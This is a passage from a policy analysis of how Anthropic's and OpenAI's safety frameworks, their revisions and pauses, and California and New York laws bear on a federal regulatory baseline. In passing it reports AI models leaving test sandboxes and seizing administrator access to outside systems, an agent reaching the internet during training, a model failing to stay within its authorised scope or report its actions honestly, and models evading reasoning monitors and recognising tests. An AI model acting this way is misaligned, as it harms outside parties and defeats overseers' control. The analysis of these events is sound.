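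An agency would also have to settle the scope of its rule before it could say how much of the risk the pledges cover. If a U.S. rule would not apply to a Chinese developer, that developer's risk is the same with and without the rule and drops out of the comparison. If the rule would apply to any model offered to American users, the same developer's risk is included and lowers the share that the pledges cover. The agency would then need an estimate of each developer's share of the risk, which none of the three pledges requires anyone to produce.

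## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise that was rewritten

The joint pledges let each company set and change its own thresholds, so the pledges' value in a baseline depends on how long each company's framework lasts. Anthropic was the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Most revisions were small, but the one in February 2026 removed the central promise, which was to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities.

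### The promise to pause and its early revisions

Anthropic wrote the policy as a set of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

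Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the safeguards would not be ready in time. In 2023 it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures, according to the wording the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*).

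Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which grew over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, traces it through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, but it would then have to press the U.S. government for regulation. A competitor with weaker safeguards is far more ordinary than an imminent catastrophe, so the promise was already much weaker in 2024 than the headline suggested.

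Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic tested its models. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, swapped some of the specified tasks for others, left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and failed to design one set of tests to show a required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully riskier, which is plausible for lapses this small.

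More important, Anthropic fixed two of them by changing the policy. After the late tests, it extended the testing interval from three months to six. After the missing margin, it replaced the fixed margin with a rough estimate of how capabilities would grow. Both changes may have been sensible, but the same conduct would have shown fewer faults under the new version. An analyst measuring adherence therefore has to choose which version to use.

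In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic stopped promising to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. That May, it activated ASL-3 for the first time and, in version 2.2, narrowed what ASL-3 security had to withstand, excluding sophisticated insiders and any insider under pressure from a state. Anthropic argued that a weapons threat on this scale was more likely to come from many users tricking the model than from an employee stealing it. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the company relaxed part of the standard just as it fell due.

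### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Early in 2026, Anthropic's models were getting close to another threshold. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model with harmful goals. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling out the capability was becoming hard and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the duty to produce the affirmative case.

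The table compares the policy just before that rewrite with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, unless competitors go ahead without them | Anthropic will delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors have strong safeguards |
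| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Safeguards fixed in advance for the next levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic may revise |
| Risk reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
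| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Published review by independent experts, in some cases |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now lists the measures Anthropic expects to take alone separately from those it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also says the goals in the roadmap are public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

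Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one. Anthropic kept its internal channels for reporting violations and its yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

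The four revisions after version 3.0 both tightened and loosened the policy. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted parts of a public report, but let it share the unredacted version with as few as 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff.

Version 3.4 also changed the automated-research threshold again. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic clarified that a steady overall rate would not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI tools.

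### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that the original policy had partly worked. Working towards ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Anthropic's models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and it expected some later safeguards to be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

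Its central argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response.

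Many critics accept part of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But according to Mowshowitz, he objects that people had relied on the promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that it was ready to pause if it could not protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had publicly insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says he meant that the policy set clear conditions, not that those conditions would stay the same.

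Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the disagreement is partly about what the word "commitment" means. An analyst doesn't need to settle that question. Employees' statements about the policy, however sincere, were a poor guide to whether it would last, while the clause allowing revisions was a good one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others correctly predicted that competition would erode the promise.

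Williams and Freund first viewed the new policy negatively, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, the Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company, and they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow. But Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, and they feared that other developers would cite the change as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding any transparency in return.

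If they are right to doubt that Anthropic would have paused, the promise was never likely to hold. Removing it from the baseline then changes the forecast very little, and any earlier forecast that relied on it was mistaken.

### What Anthropic did

The strongest evidence of adherence is that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as its policy required. Anthropic reports that it has worked to improve them since. The safeguards include software that screens what users ask and what the model answers, access controls for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters.

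Anthropic has also kept most of its newer promises so far. It published its first Risk Report alongside version 3.0 of the policy and another in August. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists the changes made to the policy in between. By April the company had started the ambitious security projects named in the roadmap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months before the target date. Anthropic itself judged that the system did better than the outsiders it pays for this work.

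Independent evaluators are starting to appear. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk teams. They may publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the access still falls short of what an employee would have, but METR can see far more than the public documents on which earlier scores of AI companies relied.

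METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase came from AI's own help. That is close to the doubling that version 3.4 uses as its threshold, though the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and a longer record of progress. Several of Anthropic's remaining promises take effect only when Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold. If a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether it has been crossed, an analyst should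 not assume that the promises will take effect on time.

CNA's *Anthropic discloses month-long training pause, AI security breaches in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic disclosed, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft. Anthropic had also discovered that four of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a testing environment that should have been sealed was connected to the internet. One of them used a password it had found to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity tests and, in the summer of 2026, pausing the riskier environments in which it trains models by trial and error.

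On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. The company paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later models. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI.

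These actions are costly. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the November announcement, but one day's trading cannot show that investors welcome delays. For a baseline, the length of a pause matters less than the work done during it. Anthropic is moving engineers to safety work and building new systems to protect its model weights, and those safeguards could keep reducing risk after training resumes.

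Anthropic therefore paused after giving up its promise to pause. It cited security, the escaped models and a wish to meet a higher standard, none of which was a requirement of its policy. A forecast based only on the text of version 3.4 would have missed these actions. Yet a pause at the company's discretion is harder to project over ten years than one with a stated trigger, and part of Anthropic's pause may be anticipatory compliance. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the steps as a demonstration of his belief in five principles for legislation, which he hopes Congress will adopt. If Congress never acted, Anthropic might carry on out of conviction, or it might decide that it was slowing down alone and stop. The essay also calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

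### What an analyst in 2024 would have counted

Suppose that at the end of 2024 an agency was analysing a rule that would require developers to filter out help with biological weapons, protect their model weights against state-backed thieves, and hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's policy at the time included all three measures, at least for some level of capability. An analyst who took the policy at face value would have put them in the baseline for Anthropic's share of the risk.

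Anthropic introduced the filters within five months, and they were still in place in 2026. Its commitment to security against states became a recommendation to the industry, so an analyst could no longer count on it, although Anthropic was still working towards something similar through its roadmap. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold models back. That promise would have been in force for about 14 months of an analysis covering the ten years from January 2025.

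The analyst could have foreseen some of this without inside knowledge. In 2024 Anthropic had specified ASL-3 in detail but had barely defined the level above it, it had just widened the exception for competitors, and it could rewrite the policy with its board's approval. Each was a reason to doubt that the policy would last. But the analyst could not have predicted from the text that Anthropic would pause in 2026 for reasons of its own.

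Anthropic's choice of what to keep also resembles that of the machine makers who fitted the cheap switches and left out the expensive ones. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 alone at reasonable cost, and it turned the measures it thought too demanding for one company into recommendations. A federal rule would then add little to filters, at least at Anthropic, but most of the cost of tighter security would still count as a cost of the rule. An analyst who gave the policy one average credit for both filters and security would underestimate the rule's cost.

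### Counting a promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has built or is about to build a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it must at least match their safeguards before continuing.

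To count a promise like this, the analyst has to estimate how likely the condition is in a world without the rule and how likely Anthropic is to keep its word if the condition holds, then multiply the two. A clear lead looks improbable, since Amodei himself says that U.S. developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI. The other condition requires every competitor to have strong safeguards, so one company without them is enough for it to fail. If there are four competitors and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is 24 per cent, so the credit for this clause cannot exceed 0.24 even if Anthropic is certain to keep its word.

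Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose three developers are each responsible for a third of the risk, and all three have promised the same safeguard. Left to its own judgement, each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it.

| How the promises are related | Average credit | Chance that all three drop the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides independently | 0.80 | 0.8% |
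| Each drops the safeguard if any other does | 0.51 | 49% |

In the bottom row, the safeguard survives only if no developer abandons it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. The average credit falls by more than a third, although no developer has become less willing to keep its promise. An analyst who assessed each framework separately and added up the results would get the top row. Real developers probably fall between the two rows, because a company may keep a cheap safeguard even after a rival drops it, as Anthropic says it will do with ASL-3.

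Developers' promises can fail together even when none contains a formal condition, because the developers all face the same investors, the same political climate and much the same pressure from the fastest competitor. Others could therefore follow Anthropic in weakening their frameworks, as Williams and Freund worry.

The link can also lead companies to adopt safeguards. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, and Amodei argues that good practices spread because companies compete for recruits who care about them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to let in embedded evaluators. Such imitation could raise the average credit, but it also makes the outcomes more extreme, because the whole industry would tend to be careful or careless at the same time. In the table row with an average of 0.51, the developers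 either all keep the safeguard or all drop it, so the average matches neither outcome. A decision-maker would learn more from two baselines, one for each outcome.

The condition also changes what the rule achieves. If a federal rule made every American competitor adopt strong safeguards, Anthropic would lose its main stated reason for holding back. Some of the improvement at Anthropic would then be a benefit of the rule, even though the company had always said it wanted to improve. An analyst who looked only at developers without a framework would miss that benefit. But the condition covers every relevant competitor, including any in China that the rule could not reach. If one of those developers came close to the threshold with weak safeguards, the condition could fail even with the rule in force, and only the improvements the rule itself required of Anthropic would be certain.

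## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: disputed adherence and real pauses

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and later paused anyway. OpenAI's record is harder to judge, because the wording that mattered most in 2026 had been in place since April 2025 and people disagree about whether the company followed it. In February a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking one line of its safety framework. Between August and November the company halted training of its most capable models twice, released one model with its hacking abilities restricted, and withheld another.

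### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three capabilities and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat.

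| Capability | A High model could | OpenAI then requires | A Critical model could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help a novice make a known weapon | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before release | Help an expert develop a dangerous new one |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
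| AI self-improvement | Act as a skilled research assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automate AI research |

Safeguards against misuse stop customers from doing harm with a model, for example by training it to refuse. Safeguards against misalignment protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's intentions, for example by monitoring what it does and limiting its internet access. OpenAI calls its lists of possible safeguards illustrative, so an analyst cannot tell from the text alone how strict the safeguards for a High rating must be.

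For a Critical model, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework's strictest promise therefore lasts only until OpenAI writes a standard it considers good enough.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints, makes recommendations but cannot block a release by withholding one. A board committee oversees the process, and the full board can reverse a decision. Predicting whether OpenAI will follow the framework therefore largely means predicting how one executive will weigh safety against a launch date.

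### The 2025 revision and the clause about rivals

The first version had four risk levels. The second dropped Low and Medium, which OpenAI said had no operational role in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion, and Fortune (2025) reported that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The changes on persuasion and disinformation would greatly affect the baseline for a rule on election manipulation but hardly affect the baseline for a rule on mass-casualty weapons.

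Critics objected most to a line in which OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause in the framework is narrower. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards in the same capability area only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, says publicly that it is doing so, and stays more protective than the rival.

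The clause is also a weaker reason to discount the framework than it looks, at least for misuse. If a rival offers the same dangerous help without filters, some attackers will use the rival's model instead. If four in five did, OpenAI's filter would prevent only a fifth of the harm it used to prevent, even if the filter stayed the same. The baseline has to include that loss whether or not OpenAI invokes the clause. This argument fails for misalignment and theft, because a rival's carelessness does not make an escaped or stolen OpenAI model less dangerous. Relaxing the safeguards against those risks would therefore reduce protection.

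OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so an analyst could see it happen. But when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so a lax rival could affect its judgment without any announcement. Still, OpenAI's safeguards apply unless a rival's conduct triggers an exception, whereas Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies only when its rivals' position meets a condition.

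### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI called this its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was more definite on X, calling it the first model that "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026). The protections OpenAI listed were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement against abusers.

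Five days later Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment and so breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had included this clarification in the safety report.

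Both readings come from a single row of the framework's table. One column describes the risk that a model with one ability "in conjunction with" the other could get around OpenAI's monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. The next column lists the required safeguards, including protection against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment", without stating any condition. OpenAI applies the first column's condition to the second, which makes some sense, since the safeguards exist to deal with that risk. The Midas Project reads the second column without that condition.

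Other passages make OpenAI's reading harder to accept in full. In its entry on long-range autonomy, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any tracked category, although it puts this under "potential response". An appendix lists ways to show that such safeguards are sufficient, including tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. These passages suggest that a model without long-range autonomy might need no new controls, but that OpenAI should have tested for that ability and reported the result. The framework also does not define "large-scale", so the term's meaning is open to dispute.

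The ambiguity was visible before anyone had a stake in it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" among the consequences of a High cyber rating.

No one disputes that OpenAI treated the model as High, applied safeguards against misuse, and said that the framework did not require the additional safeguards in this case. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise is an allegation, as is the claim about California law. Outsiders have little evidence about whether the model had long-range autonomy or whether OpenAI's staff used it on a large scale.

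An analyst can lower the credit without deciding who is right, because the table overstated what a High rating would produce in February 2026 in either case. If OpenAI is right, the problem is stringency, because the promise covered less than it appeared to. If the Midas Project is right, the problem is adherence, because the promise covered the case and OpenAI did not keep it.

The answer affects how the analyst treats the rest of the framework. If the promise was narrow, the analyst has reason to read other unclear sentences narrowly too, but if OpenAI broke it, the analyst has reason to doubt the clear ones as well, including the promise to halt at Critical.

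### A breach of the text and a missing safeguard

On either reading, it is unclear whether the model ran without protection. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had long monitored its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. If that monitoring covered GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI may have had much of the protection that the Midas Project said was missing, even though it had not written the report. But this is the company's own account, given six months later, and it does not name the model.

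A company can also keep a safety commitment and still leave a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. An evaluation is arguably not a "large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI could have complied fully with the disputed line and still left the model unmonitored. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to the evaluation.

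A baseline measures how much harm the safeguards prevent. The analyst should therefore lower the credit for monitoring when there is a gap in it, even if the gap breaks no rule, and take little off for a paperwork breach with equivalent monitoring in place. Outsiders mostly find the paperwork breaches, since the framework's text is public and the monitoring is not. The February exchange had settled little, and that July Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards.

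### What OpenAI held back

The table lists what OpenAI stopped, restricted or withheld after the Hugging Face incident. The last column compares each action with the 2025 framework.

| Action in 2026 | What prompted it | Did the framework call for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in part of its training, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face incident and early results from a new model, Astra | Not explicitly |
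| Pause of Astra work that fell short of new security controls, from August 7 | Internal tests that could not rule out a Critical rating | Yes, in spirit |
| Restricted release of GPT-6 Astra, September | The Critical rating | Yes, though not in this form |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | Tests of whether it stayed within its authority | Arguably |
| Second pause, from September until shortly before mid-November | An agent that reached the internet during training | Not explicitly |

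The August pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, while smaller runs continued. It said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". Experts cited by Fortune (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the hack at between $4 million and $15 million, but the delays probably cost far more.

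Anthropic did not push OpenAI into this. The same month, Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The Astra case is the best test of the framework, because it began with an evaluation and Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

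A strict reader could still object that the framework promises to "halt further development" at Critical, while some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI can answer that on August 7 it had only failed to rule out the rating, and that the new controls were the missing standard. By the time it confirmed the rating on September 1, it had described in public posts what it thought a Critical model required. It had expected to update the framework first but did not, and two weeks earlier it was still describing the revision as future work. Any departure from the text came with more protection than OpenAI had used before.

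According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. In OpenAI's tests, the released model refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Both results are OpenAI's own, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

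At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done. No capability threshold directly covers these failings, though the framework lists following instructions as an example of protection against misalignment. Withholding a finished model costs a company more than delaying a planned one, because it has already paid for the training.

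OpenAI's second pause followed another security failure. During a training run in September, a model exploited a fault in the network's settings to reach the live internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

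### After the pauses

On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving the previous version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and, for the first time in a public release, High for self-improvement. The 2025 framework requires only security controls for a High self-improvement rating, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks.

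Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through less reassuring results from the same safety report. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to trick into giving forbidden help, and adjusted their refusals in response. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These results matter for a ten-year baseline because OpenAI could keep its monitoring exactly as promised while the monitoring caught less each year. An analyst who holds the safeguard's effect constant would then overstate what the promise achieves.

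OpenAI's practices have moved ahead of its framework. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November 18, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. This monitoring covers much of what the Midas Project said was missing in February. But until a revised framework includes these practices, their only basis is OpenAI's posts, and the company could drop them without amending its formal policy.

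OpenAI could also cut back the new monitoring because of its cost. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the monitored work. Isolating a network is mostly a one-off expense, but the cost of monitoring grows with every new model and user. If a federal rule required such monitoring, the analyst would have to decide whether OpenAI would have kept paying for it without the rule.

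There are conflicting signs about how durable the framework is inside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. OpenAI says the team remains. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets state and European legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. This separation makes it easier for an analyst to identify the practices that depend on OpenAI's own choice.

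Better evidence should come from independent assessors. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months and will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. It may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it gives assessors less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Even so, they could establish what protections OpenAI actually had in place in February, which nobody outside the company could determine at the time.

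### Reading one record in two directions

The record supports discounting some of OpenAI's promises and giving more credit to others. The February dispute is evidence of how OpenAI interprets an unclear duty when a launch is at stake, while the events from August onwards are evidence of whether it will accept delay when it sees a danger itself. A company can read its obligations narrowly and still stop when it is alarmed. An analyst needs to grade the two separately because a rule might require the documented safeguards, the willingness to stop, or both.

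Pauses also differ in how strongly they indicate a standing practice of stopping when safeguards fall short. Suppose an analyst thinks OpenAI is equally likely to have such a practice or to stop only under outside pressure. After a public security failure, a pause would be likely either way, say 90 per cent if OpenAI has the practice and 80 per cent if it stops only under pressure. Seeing a pause would then raise the analyst's estimate that OpenAI has the practice from 50 to only 53 per cent.

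Holding back because of a private test result is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a standing practice would do so 60 per cent of the time and a reactive company 15 per cent. The estimate then rises to 80 per cent. The Astra slowdown and the shelving of GPT-6.1 come closest to this, but both happened within weeks of public failures, when even a reactive company would have been more careful. If a reactive company's chance of holding back was 40 per cent at such a time, the estimate reaches only 60 per cent. An analyst should therefore look for restraint in a year without public failures, which OpenAI has not yet had since it began to build Critical models.

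OpenAI itself has given a reason not to assume that its pauses will continue for long. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's proposal of December 1, the company said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had acted without knowing whether other developers kept comparable standards. It asked for common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind, but left open how to enforce them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on interviews by Axios, found that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but that neither company had decided on a general halt. An analyst could reasonably expect OpenAI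 to keep the isolated networks it has already built. Several more years of unilateral pauses are much harder to count on, because OpenAI is asking for rules that would place the same burden on its competitors.

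## State and European laws that make the frameworks binding

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates the most capable models directly. Circular A-4 tells agencies to account for regulation by other governments, so a federal analyst has to include these duties in the baseline. For each promise, the analyst has to check whether a law requires the company to keep it and whether the company could avoid the duty by rewriting the promise.

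### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

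The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it manages risks from its own internal use of a model. The law does not specify how strict any of these must be. The legislature found that major developers already used such frameworks as an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough. These findings describe the world without the law, much as an agency's baseline does. The legislature chose to regulate reporting and adherence to the frameworks, and left the choice of safeguards to the companies.

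The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include breaking the company's own framework, failing to report an incident, and making a materially false statement about compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban on false statements makes companies' public claims somewhat better evidence than they were in 2024, when Wang and colleagues scored them.

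The fine is small. For the smallest company that must have a framework, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and OpenAI probably spent several times that on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The law does not say whether a year-long lapse counts as one violation or many. The fine gives a company a reason not to skip a cheap test, but it would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to delay its best model. Such a company might worry more about the publicity of a state lawsuit.

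SB 53 also lets companies weaken their frameworks, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause, because Anthropic published both the new policy and its reasons.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the Act, copies most of California's duties, including the requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks, and also lets developers change those frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may require further reporting.

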